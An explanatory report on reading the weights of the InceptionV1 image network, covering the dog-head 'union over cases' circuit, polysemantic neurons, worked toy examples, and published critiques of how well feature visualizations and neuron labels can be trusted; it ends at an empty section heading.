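# Union over cases and superposition: two weight patterns in the image network InceptionV1

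## What are InceptionV1's weights, and what does it mean to read them?

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Researchers at Google built it for a 2014 image-recognition contest. Like other neural networks, it has layers of simple units connected by weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. A training procedure adjusts millions of weights a little at a time until the network's answers are mostly right, but it leaves no record of what any single weight is for.

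Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that people can still read many of these weights, and they described recurring patterns, two of which this report covers. In "unioning over cases", separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a neuron that responds to either. In "superposition", the network spreads the signal from a clean car detector in one layer over neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. Both patterns produce neurons that respond to more than one kind of thing. A neuron that responds to dog heads in either pose is easy to understand, but one that responds to dogs and cars combines two things with no obvious connection.

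### The network

The contest used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the classes are very similar. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog as an example. About a hundred of the classes are kinds of dog, which partly explains why so many of the network's neurons relate to dogs.

The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Three ordinary convolutions (explained below) and two pooling steps reduce it to a grid of 28 by 28 positions. Nine larger blocks follow. Szegedy and colleagues call them Inception modules, and later work names them mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Pooling after mixed3b and again after mixed4e halves the grid's width and height. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the whole grid, and a final layer turns the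 1,024 averages into scores for the 1,000 classes. The parameter counts Szegedy and colleagues list add up to roughly 6.8 million.

Inside a module the signal takes four parallel branches:

- a 1×1 convolution;
- a 1×1 convolution that squeezes the input down to fewer channels (a "bottleneck"), then a 3×3 convolution;
- the same arrangement with a 5×5 convolution;
- a pooling step, then a 1×1 convolution.

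The module then stacks the outputs of all four into one layer. The idea was to process the image at several scales at once without the cost of running large convolutions on every channel. These are the widths for the layers that matter most here, as Szegedy and colleagues give them:

| Layer | Grid | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooling | Total channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
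| mixed4b | 14×14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

The trained network in circulation differs from this in at least one small way. In the code of *neural-dream* (2020), an open-source image program that includes the network under the "mixed" names, mixed4a has 508 channels because its 3×3 branch has 204 channels instead of 208.

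The branches specialise, although nothing in the design assigns a subject to any of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found that the features concentrated on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b tend to be curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found mostly animal features on the 5×5 branches from mixed4b to mixed4e.

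### What one weight does

A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, with one number for each position in the image. The literature on this network uses "neuron" for the whole channel: one detector, with one set of weights, applied at every position. So mixed4c has 512 neurons, and each of them produces 14 × 14 = 196 activations for a single image. A label such as 4e:55 means channel 55 of mixed4e. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, puts the network at around 10,000 neurons. (The nine modules' outputs come to only about 5,500, so the larger figure must count other units too, probably the bottlenecks among them.)

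A convolution computes a later neuron's activation from the earlier neurons in a small window around the same position. Write $x_i(p)$ for the activation of earlier neuron $i$ at position $p$, and $d$ for a step away from that position (one up, two to the left, and so on). Then later neuron $j$ has the activation

$$y_j(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, x_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where $b_j$ is a constant and ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Every convolution in InceptionV1 ends in a ReLU.

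$W_{ij}$ contains all the weights through which neuron $i$ directly affects neuron $j$. For a 5×5 convolution, it is a grid of 25 numbers, one for each relative position. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the stored array as having four dimensions: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a flat grid that can be shown as an image. If the cell just below the centre holds 0.5 and the earlier neuron has an activation of 2 at that position, it adds 1 to the later neuron's sum. With −0.5 in the cell, it would subtract 1. Since a ReLU never lets an activation go below zero, the sign of the weight alone determines whether the earlier neuron excites the later one (positive) or inhibits it (negative).

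The curve detectors of mixed3b show what a real grid can look like. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, and get their input largely from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lay along an arc shaped like the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. For an early detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc were negative. One can read from these weights that the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up along the arc, and that pieces bending the wrong way suppress it.

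Many of these neurons come after a bottleneck, so the published pictures use a single grid to show the product of the 1×1 convolution and the 3×3 or 5×5 convolution that follows it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU between the two.

Voss and colleagues call such products "expanded weights" and describe a case, over a longer stretch of the network, where they are misleading. Certain neurons in mixed3b detect the boundaries of objects, partly from a change between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. They detect this change using intermediate neurons that fine texture excites on one side and inhibits on the other. Some of these intermediate neurons face one way and some the opposite way, so the two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied out. Someone reading the expanded weights would then conclude that fine texture makes no difference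 to a boundary detector, when it in fact strongly raises or lowers the detector's activation, depending on the image.

The number of weights also makes them hard to read. Once the bottleneck is multiplied out, a single neuron on the 5×5 branch of mixed4d has a 5×5 grid of weights from each of mixed4c's 512 neurons, or 12,800 weights in total. Researchers usually look at the largest weights and ignore the many small ones. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small weights matter.

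### How a neuron gets a name

A grid is of little use without knowing what the neurons it connects detect. Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which keeps its instructions but loses its variable names. The first layer's inputs are just red, green and blue, so their meaning is already known. In every other layer, somebody has to work out what the inputs mean before reading the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the project, Olah splits the job into understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them, two steps the slides call "not at all easy".

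The main tool for the first step is feature visualization, which produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how to change the image to raise the neuron's activation, make that change, and repeat, 2,560 times for most of their pictures. On its own, this procedure produces images full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but has no recognizable pattern. They therefore shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They also represent the image in a form that makes fine noise develop more slowly.

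The older method is to search the training pictures for those that activate the neuron, called dataset examples. These photographs may also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside whatever activates the neuron. An optimized image shows what causes the neuron to activate, because everything in it is there because it raised the activation. But optimization usually yields one extreme image, which can miss half of what the neuron responds to. Dataset examples show the whole range, including pictures that activate the neuron only moderately.

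A single optimized image can be misleading. The one for neuron 143 of mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, which suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads, but fur texture is a better description. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images together, with a term in the objective that pushed them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The dataset examples also fit fur texture, including a spoon whose colour and surface resembled dog fur. For neuron 409 of mixed4b, a case from Olah's talk, the optimized image helped to interpret the dataset examples. These were dog heads, but a detector of snouts or of some special head fur might pick out the same photographs. The optimized image combined snout, eyes and fur in the layout of a head, which supports the label "dog head".

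How easy the optimized images are to interpret depends on the layer. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes textures in mixed3a and mixed3b, parts of objects starting in mixed4a, many wheel detectors and neurons for dogs on leads in mixed4c, and mostly "nonsensical collages" in mixed5b. Bozoukov, who worked on mixed4a to mixed4e, also found the optimized images there very abstract and relied on dataset examples to interpret them.

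Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors much more thoroughly, using artificial curves and rotated photographs, and they wrote a set of weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour. They say some of these tests become a lot of work for higher-level neurons, so a label like "car detector" generally rests on less evidence. In his talk, Olah counts about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons as understood quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. The dog-head and car circuits are in deeper layers.

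### Features, circuits and motifs

*Zoom In*, published on 10 March 2020, makes three claims that its authors label speculative. All six authors worked at OpenAI, and the essay draws on research by the company's Clarity team. The authors took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about biological cells in 1839. Two of his claims have lasted, and the third was badly wrong.

The first claim is that features are the basic unit of neural networks, and that people can understand them. A feature here is a quantity computed from the input, such as how much the image at some position looks like a wheel. Often a single neuron represents it, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For instance, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had shown that adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics gives a direction,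 and that the image optimized to activate it is a black-and-white mosaic. They also found that random directions often look meaningful, but less often than single neurons do, which is a practical reason to start with neurons.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can understand these too. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. When the features are single neurons in adjacent layers, those weights are the grids described above. When the features are directions, $n_1$ lists how much each earlier neuron contributes to one feature, and $n_2$ does the same for a later feature. The weight between the two features is then $n_1 W n_2^{\top}$, which multiplies every neuron-to-neuron weight by the two neurons' contributions and sums the results. Bozoukov (2025) still uses this definition word for word.

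The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The authors' evidence, which they call anecdotal, is that they had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several other image networks.

A motif is more abstract than a circuit because it is a pattern of connection that recurs in many circuits, whatever their subject. *Zoom In* names three motifs: equivariance, union over cases and superposition. In equivariance, a change in the input corresponds to a matching change across a family of neurons. For example, when a curve is rotated, a different curve detector fires, and its weights are a rotated copy of the first detector's weights.

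The word "motif" comes from systems biology, and Cammarata brought the connection to the team. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) took the term from sequence analysis and applied it to the network through which a bacterium's genes regulate each other. In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) defined it statistically as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in the real network than in randomized ones.

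*Zoom In* applies no such test. It calls a pattern a motif because the pattern kept turning up, which is a weaker standard. It is hard to see how the biologists' test could be applied directly, because counting patterns of links works when most possible links are absent. In a convolution, every input channel has some weight to every output channel, so a list of links would hardly distinguish one part of the network from another. In his talk, Olah lists as an open question whether anything analogous exists for networks that are not sparse.

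### Neurons with several meanings

Weights are easiest to read when each neuron stands for one thing, but neuron 4e:55 stands for several. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert came across it in 2017, when their set of varied images for it showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimized images for 4e:55 contain recognizable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues conclude that the neuron is not picking up a shared property, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes. Different objects can cause the same reaction because they look alike, as with the satellite dishes and sombreros that the appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions for mixed4e.

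A polysemantic neuron, such as 4e:55, responds to several unrelated things. "Multifaceted" is the broader term for any neuron that responds to several different cases, so it covers both 4e:55 and the dog-head neuron that accepts both poses. A pure neuron responds to only one feature. According to the appendix, polysemantic neurons start to appear in mixed4d, one layer after the car detector.

Weights are hard to read when neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, 25 possible connections share a single grid of numbers, and there is no way to look at any of them separately.

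## How does the network join left-facing and right-facing dog heads?

Each neuron in the dog-head circuit has a single label, such as "dog head facing left", so its weights are easier to interpret than those of a neuron like 4e:55. The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways across three of these layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The circuit ends with neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

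### The two pathways

The circuit diagram in *Zoom In* links to fourteen neurons: two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b and two in mixed4c. One of them is 4b:409, the "dog head" neuron from Olah's talk.

Along the pathways, neurons come in pairs that detect mirror images of the same thing. Such a pair is equivariant, because flipping a photograph left to right moves the activity from one neuron to its partner. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes flipped pairs as common in the middle layers of InceptionV1, where families of rotated detectors, such as the curve detectors, become less prominent. Its examples of flipped pairs include detectors for dog snouts, S-shaped curves and a human beside an animal.

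At each step the two pathways also inhibit each other. A neuron for left-facing heads has positive weights to the next neuron in its own pathway and negative weights to the matching neuron in the right-facing pathway.

The weight grids also show where in the image each part has to be. In mixed4b, two "head with neck" neurons receive input from the dog-head neurons of mixed4a. A left-facing animal has its head to the left of its neck, and a head excites the left-facing neuron only when it is on that side. The right-facing neuron has the opposite arrangement. Going by their channel numbers (429 and 443) and the branch widths given earlier, both neurons are on the 5×5 branch, where Bozoukov also found left-facing and right-facing animal features in 2025. Neighbouring cells of the 14×14 grid are 16 pixels apart, so a 5×5 window extends two cells, or 32 pixels, to either side of its centre.

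The union step happens in the neurons at the end of the circuit, which have positive weights from both pathways. For each pose, the positive weights extend from the centre of the grid to one side, which depends on the pose. Olah and colleagues explain that this lets the snouts converge on the same point. A left-facing head whose middle is one cell to the right of the window's centre has its snout near the centre, as does a right-facing head one cell to the left. Both heads therefore excite the final neuron at the same position, roughly where the snout is.

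The mirrored weights are what make the final neuron invariant, meaning that its response stays the same when the dog turns round. Write $x_L$ and $x_R$ for the activations of the left-facing and right-facing neurons, $W$ for the grid from the left-facing one, and $\bar d$ for a step $d$ with left and right swapped. If the grid from the right-facing neuron is an exact mirror image, the final neuron computes

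$$y(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_d W(d)\,x_L(p+d) + \sum_d W(\bar d)\,x_R(p+d)\Big)$$

Flipping the photograph swaps $x_L$ and $x_R$ and mirrors their positions. This also swaps the two sums, so the neuron has the same activation as before, now at the mirrored position. In the real network the symmetry is only approximate. According to the article on equivariance, one member of a family may be wired slightly differently from the others or have a small exception.

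Olah and colleagues mention in a footnote that parts of a head also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways, which bypass the left-facing and right-facing neurons. They do not say how much these pathways contribute.

### Why one neuron is not enough

Olah and colleagues point out that a neuron could detect dog heads facing either way much more crudely, by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They were somewhat surprised that gradient descent, the training procedure, could learn to handle the two orientations separately.

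To see the benefit of separate cases, suppose four signals are each 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is absent: snout on the left ($s_L$), snout on the right ($s_R$), ear on the left ($e_L$) and ear on the right ($e_R$). A left-facing head has its snout on the left and its ear on the right, and a right-facing head has the reverse. A good detector should accept these two combinations and reject a snout and an ear on the same side, since that is not a head in profile.

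Try to do this with one neuron that fires when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Call the weights $a_1$ for $s_L$, $a_2$ for $s_R$, $a_3$ for $e_L$ and $a_4$ for $e_R$. Accepting the two heads requires

$$a_1 + a_4 > \theta \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 + a_3 > \theta,$$

so all four weights together must exceed $2\theta$. Rejecting the two wrong arrangements requires

$$a_1 + a_3 \le \theta \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 + a_4 \le \theta,$$

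so the same four weights must add up to at most $2\theta$. Both cannot hold. Changing the threshold does not help, and neither do negative weights.

A convolutional neuron can partly avoid this problem because it applies the same weights at every position, so its weights can be centred on the snout and accept an ear on either side. One neuron with a weight of 2 for a central snout, 1 for each ear and a threshold of 2.5 accepts both heads and rejects a pair of ears without a snout. But the problem returns when a second part lies off-centre. With the snout in the middle, a left-facing dog has both ear and neck on the right, and a right-facing dog has both on the left. To accept these and reject an ear on one side with a neck on the other, the weights of the two accepted pairs would again have to sum to more than those of the two rejected pairs, which is impossible because both sums contain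 the same four weights. So a single neuron can accept one part on either side of the snout, but it cannot check that several parts are consistent with the same facing direction.

Two layers solve the original problem easily. Let the first layer contain one neuron for each case,

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_L + e_R - 1), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_R + e_L - 1),$$

and let the second layer add them, $U = L + R$.

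| Parts present | L | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout left, ear right (head facing left) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout right, ear left (head facing right) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout left, ear left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout right, ear right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four parts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The union depends on the two ReLUs in the first layer. Without them, $U$ would equal $s_L + s_R + e_L + e_R - 2$, which only counts parts and is the jumble detector. Researchers compute expanded weights by multiplying the two layers together, which has the same effect as removing those ReLUs. A union over cases and a jumble detector can therefore have identical expanded weights. The boundary detectors in *Visualizing Weights* raised a similar difficulty. Researchers have to look at the neurons in between to see that the network separates left from right.

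### What the inhibition adds

So far the example leaves out the inhibition between the pathways. Add a further pair of neurons, in which each case subtracts some multiple $a$ of the other:

$$L' = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - aR), \qquad R' = \mathrm{ReLU}(R - aL), \qquad U = L' + R'$$

When only one case is present, $U$ is 1 whatever the value of $a$, so the strength of the inhibition affects $U$ only when there is evidence for both cases.

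| Inhibition $a$ | One case (L = 1, R = 0) | Both cases (L = 1, R = 1) | Uneven evidence (L = 1, R = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

With $a = 0.5$, $U$ behaves like the logical operation OR, which is true when at least one of its inputs is true. With $a = 1$, it behaves like XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one input is true. $U$ is then the difference between $L$ and $R$, ignoring the sign.

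Olah and colleagues write that because of the mutual inhibition, the circuit "actually has some XOR like properties". They do not give the strength of the inhibition, so we cannot place the circuit on this scale. But they do describe inhibition at each step, and its effect accumulates. With two rounds at $a = 0.5$, a single case still gives 1, while two cases at full strength shrink from 1 each to 0.5 each, then to 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5. This is closer to XOR than one round would give.

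Repeating the inhibition also amplifies small differences, which Olah and colleagues suggest is its purpose. If $L = 1$ and $R = 0.8$, the head looks only slightly more left-facing than right-facing. One round at $a = 0.5$ reduces these values to 0.6 and 0.3, and a second reduces them to 0.45 and 0. The weaker interpretation is gone, but the stronger one has also lost more than half its strength.

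An "XOR-like" network can still work on a photograph of two dogs facing each other, because the weights cover only the convolution's window and heads in different parts of the picture need not affect each other. A single head turned towards the camera would be a better test. If it gave equal evidence for both poses, a strict XOR would miss it, unless the direct pathways in the footnote compensated.

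### How well the circuit has been tested

Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors and recommend these as a general toolkit. They applied only some of them to dog heads.

| Evidence | Curve detectors | Dog heads |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Curves | A dog head with impossible geometry |
| Dataset examples | Curves in the expected orientation | Dog heads |
| Synthetic images | Responses to drawn curves of many shapes and orientations | A suggestion to use a 3D model, without measurements |
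| Joint tuning | Rotating a photograph passes the activity to the next detector | No equivalent test with flipped photographs |
| Weights that build the feature | Simpler curves arranged along an arc | The mirrored pathways |
| Later neurons that use the feature | Circles, spirals and 3D curvature | The final neurons use the oriented heads |
| Hand-written weights | Largely reproduce the behaviour | None |

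The largest gap is in the last row, because nobody appears to have rebuilt the dog-head neurons by hand, as *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did for curve neurons. *Curve Circuits* compared the hand-built neurons with the natural ones on artificial curves and found that the two responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. According to Olah's slides, this work reimplemented hundreds of neurons over five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the weights. It shows that the paper's explanation is sufficient to produce something like the observed behaviour. The toy network above shows that two cases and a sum can solve a simplified problem, but it doesn't test whether the weights in InceptionV1 would still work if someone removed everything except the two pathways.

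*Zoom In* promised a different test in a later article, which would return to the dog-head circuit and check the theory by editing the weights. That article does not appear in the Circuits thread, the Distill series that *Zoom In* opened. The thread's nine listed articles include three on curves and high-low frequency detectors, and others on early vision, visualizing weights and the network's branches. The closest is the December 2020 article on equivariance, which shows left-facing and right-facing heads combining into a pose-invariant detector and points out the flipped weights, but reports no edits to this circuit.

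The slides for Olah's talk at a computer-vision tutorial in June 2020 include one edit to the network. According to a slide on how the researchers know they are not fooling themselves, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify right-facing animals. This is evidence for the circuit, because removing one oriented neuron should have made little difference if the direct pathways were enough on their own.

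But the slide gives the result in a single line, without the number of photographs, the size of the drop in accuracy or the classes the network predicted instead. It doesn't report what happened to left-facing animals, so the neuron might just be important for animals in general. Removing a whole neuron also doesn't test the rest of the theory. Setting only the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero would show how XOR-like the circuit is, and swapping the two mirrored grids in the union step would show whether it matters where the snouts meet.

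### Does the network need to know where the parts are?

When *Zoom In* appeared, there was already evidence that image networks rely little on shape. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified these images by shape ("cat"), while convolutional networks mostly identified them by texture ("elephant"). If InceptionV1 also recognizes dogs mainly by their fur, an elaborate circuit for the layout of the head would seem to contribute little.

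A related objection is that a network can classify many images without using the arrangement of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which compute evidence for each class from small patches of the image and average it, so moving the patches around makes no difference. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among the network's top five answers 87.6 per cent of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it was among them 80.5 per cent of the time.

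Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall layout. Top-five accuracy for VGG-16, a standard image network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. In another test they masked patches of an image separately and together, to see whether the effect of masking one patch depended on masking the others. VGG-16 showed few interactions between patches more than 30 pixels apart.

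These results make the jumble detector a serious alternative, but they do not show that InceptionV1 uses one. A BagNet can classify most ImageNet pictures without using the arrangement of their parts, but Brendel and Bethge did not include InceptionV1 in their comparison, and they found that interactions between distant parts were greater in networks deeper and more accurate than VGG-16. Also, if texture alone is enough to classify many of the pictures, a classifier's accuracy can stay high even when one of its circuits stops working.

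Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the cue-conflict experiment more directly. The competing texture in its pictures covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage in networks that add up evidence over the whole image. The textures also contained pieces of contour, so a network that chose "texture" could have been responding partly to local shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept.

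Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories. A ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network, kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83 per cent when the pictures were cut into a 3×3 grid and the pieces shuffled, but only 28 per cent with a 6×6 grid, where people kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Newer training methods reduced this dependence, and a ResNet-50 trained with them kept 62 per cent on the 6×6 grid.

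This answers the texture objection better than the one about unordered parts. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. A small dog's head could fit whole in a 75-pixel piece, but cutting the picture into 37-pixel pieces would often separate the snout from the ear. The dog-head circuit works at about this scale, since its 5×5 windows extend up to 32 pixels either side of the centre, and somewhat further because each earlier neuron has its own window. A network could therefore be quite sensitive to how the parts of a head fit together but not very sensitive to where the head is relative to the legs.

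The weights are more direct evidence than any of these accuracy figures. We would not expect a neuron that detected only a jumble of parts, regardless of their arrangement, to accept a head on only one side of the neck. Still, Olah and colleagues chose this circuit because they found it particularly interesting, so it may not be typical of how the network recognizes animals.

### Can the neurons' labels be trusted?

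The dog-head labels come largely from optimized images and dataset examples, a combination that Olah and colleagues treat as strong evidence. The optimized images call for more caution, however, because a later paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, concluded that they convey less causal understanding than researchers had thought.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimized images are meaningless. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from images undergoing optimization. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the signal of the original neuron, which might detect feathers. During optimization it passes on a different signal, so the picture might show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. With such circuits on every neuron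 of the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Nobody suspects that anyone tampered with the original InceptionV1 in this way, so their test of the unmodified network is more relevant. For each class in the last layer, they compared the activity caused by the optimized image with the activity caused by real photographs of that class. If an optimized "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate similar neurons to photographs of cats in the layers leading up to the last. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for optimized images and photographs of the same class was about as dissimilar as the activity for photographs of two different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

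Optimized images also call for caution because they show where a neuron's activation is highest, and very different functions can have their maximum in the same place. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about a function, knowing its highest and lowest points cannot guarantee useful predictions about the values in between, not even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

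The comparison with photographs did not test images optimized for the dog-head neurons. It covered optimized images only for the last layer, and the dog-head neurons are several modules earlier. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using optimized images to explore and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. They note that Olah and colleagues recommend the same combination, but add that even this may not be reliable, because other work has shown that dataset examples can also be manipulated.

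The weights offer a partial check on the labels. If two neurons with mirror-image labels also have mirror-image weights, the symmetry is hard to explain as an accident of the optimization. But symmetry alone would not distinguish a left-facing dog head from, say, fur that lies in a particular direction, which also has a mirror image. Testing the neurons on flipped photographs and on heads rendered at controlled angles could separate these possibilities. Both are among the tests that Olah and colleagues described for curves or proposed for dogs.

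## Where else do networks and brains build invariance from separate cases?

The dog-head circuit is deep in InceptionV1, where testing is difficult. The network's simplest union over cases is close to the input, in the second convolution, and joins two kinds of edge.

### Edges with either side dark

The first convolution, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes. It multiplies the pixels beneath it by the stripes and adds up the results. The sum is large and positive when an edge has the right orientation and its light side falls on a light stripe. If light and dark are swapped, the sum is equally large but negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other, so the second responds to the edges the first misses.

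In the next layer, conv2d1, some neurons called complex Gabors have positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation and from their negatives, which the Circuits thread calls "reciprocal" filters. Complex Gabors respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and their response changes little when the edge shifts slightly. Because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, a single weight connects each earlier channel to each later one, and the union happens at one position.

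Suppose an edge gives one Gabor filter the sum $x = 3$. Its partner gets $-3$, so after the ReLUs the two neurons output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Exchanging light and dark makes $x = -3$. The outputs are now 0 and 3, and the total is still 3. In general,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

Without the ReLUs, the total would be $x - x = 0$ for every image, so the expanded weights from the pixels to this toy neuron are all zero, even though it responds strongly to edges. An experiment from 2022, covered later, trained small networks to compute the same function.

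Unlike the dog-head pathways, this pair does not need mutual inhibition. At any one position, $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive, so OR and XOR give the same result.

The real network also has a 3×3 max pooling layer, which Szegedy and colleagues placed between the two convolutions, so conv2d1 receives each Gabor neuron's largest activation in a small neighbourhood. If one filter's sums at three neighbouring positions are −1, 3 and −1, pooling passes on 3 from that filter and 1 from its partner, for a total of 4. Exchanging light and dark swaps the 3 and the 1 and leaves the total at 4. The neuron's response still doesn't depend on which side is dark, but it no longer equals exactly $|x|$. Taking a maximum over positions is also a kind of union, which the designers built in.

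### Families that feed invariant neurons

The Gabor pairs are a small equivariant family. Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance describes several circuits in which a family like this feeds an invariant neuron. In one, colour-contrast detectors that respond to green on one side and purple on the other, each at its own orientation, feed a neuron for a green centre surrounded by purple. To the right of a green centre, the colour changes from green on the left to purple on the right, so a detector for that change should excite the neuron from the right-hand side of the window. The detector for the opposite change should excite it from the left. The region of positive weights rotates with the detector's orientation.

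The network also uses this pattern in reverse. The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They get their input from two groups of neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and both groups have little preference for orientation. The weights rotate with the orientation of the later neuron instead of the earlier one.

Olah and colleagues class both the colour circuit and the dog-head circuit as "equivariant→invariant", but only the dog-head circuit is a union in the sense of accepting alternatives. A dog's head faces left or right, and the circuit accepts either. A green spot on purple has edges of every orientation at once, and a circle has curves of every orientation, so their detectors combine parts of one figure.

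| Earlier neurons | Later neuron | Relation between the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters and their negatives | Complex Gabor | Alternatives |
| Colour contrasts of all hues across a line | Line detector | Alternatives |
| High-low frequency detectors with fine texture on either side | Boundary detector | Alternatives |
| Dog heads facing left and right | Dog head in either pose | Alternatives |
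| Curves of all orientations | Circle detector | Parts of one figure |
| Green-purple contrasts of several orientations | Green centre, purple surround | Parts of one figure |

Researchers cannot tell from the weights alone whether a neuron responds to either of two inputs or needs both. A neuron with a weight of 1 from each input responds to either one if its constant $b$ is 0. If $b = -1$ and each input is at most 1, it needs both. The weight grids do not include the constant, so researchers would also have to check whether one input alone can activate the neuron.

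The boundary detectors in mixed3b, whose expanded weights are misleading, are a well-documented union over cases. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a and traces their weights into mixed3b. Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. Detectors for a vertical change in texture excite it along a vertical line, and the weights are similar whichever side has the fine texture. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the strongest weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

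A union can also work through inhibition. One mixed3a neuron responds to black-and-white regions. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour can silence it. The neuron therefore computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …).

Finding an equivariant family by hand can take a lot of work, which is one reason researchers later became interested in group crosscoders, a method for finding such families automatically. Olah and colleagues also checked their families by training a new network on ImageNet with half its neurons forced to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. This suggests that they had correctly recognised the neurons in each of those families as rotated versions of one feature.

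### Do mirrored photographs produce mirrored neurons?

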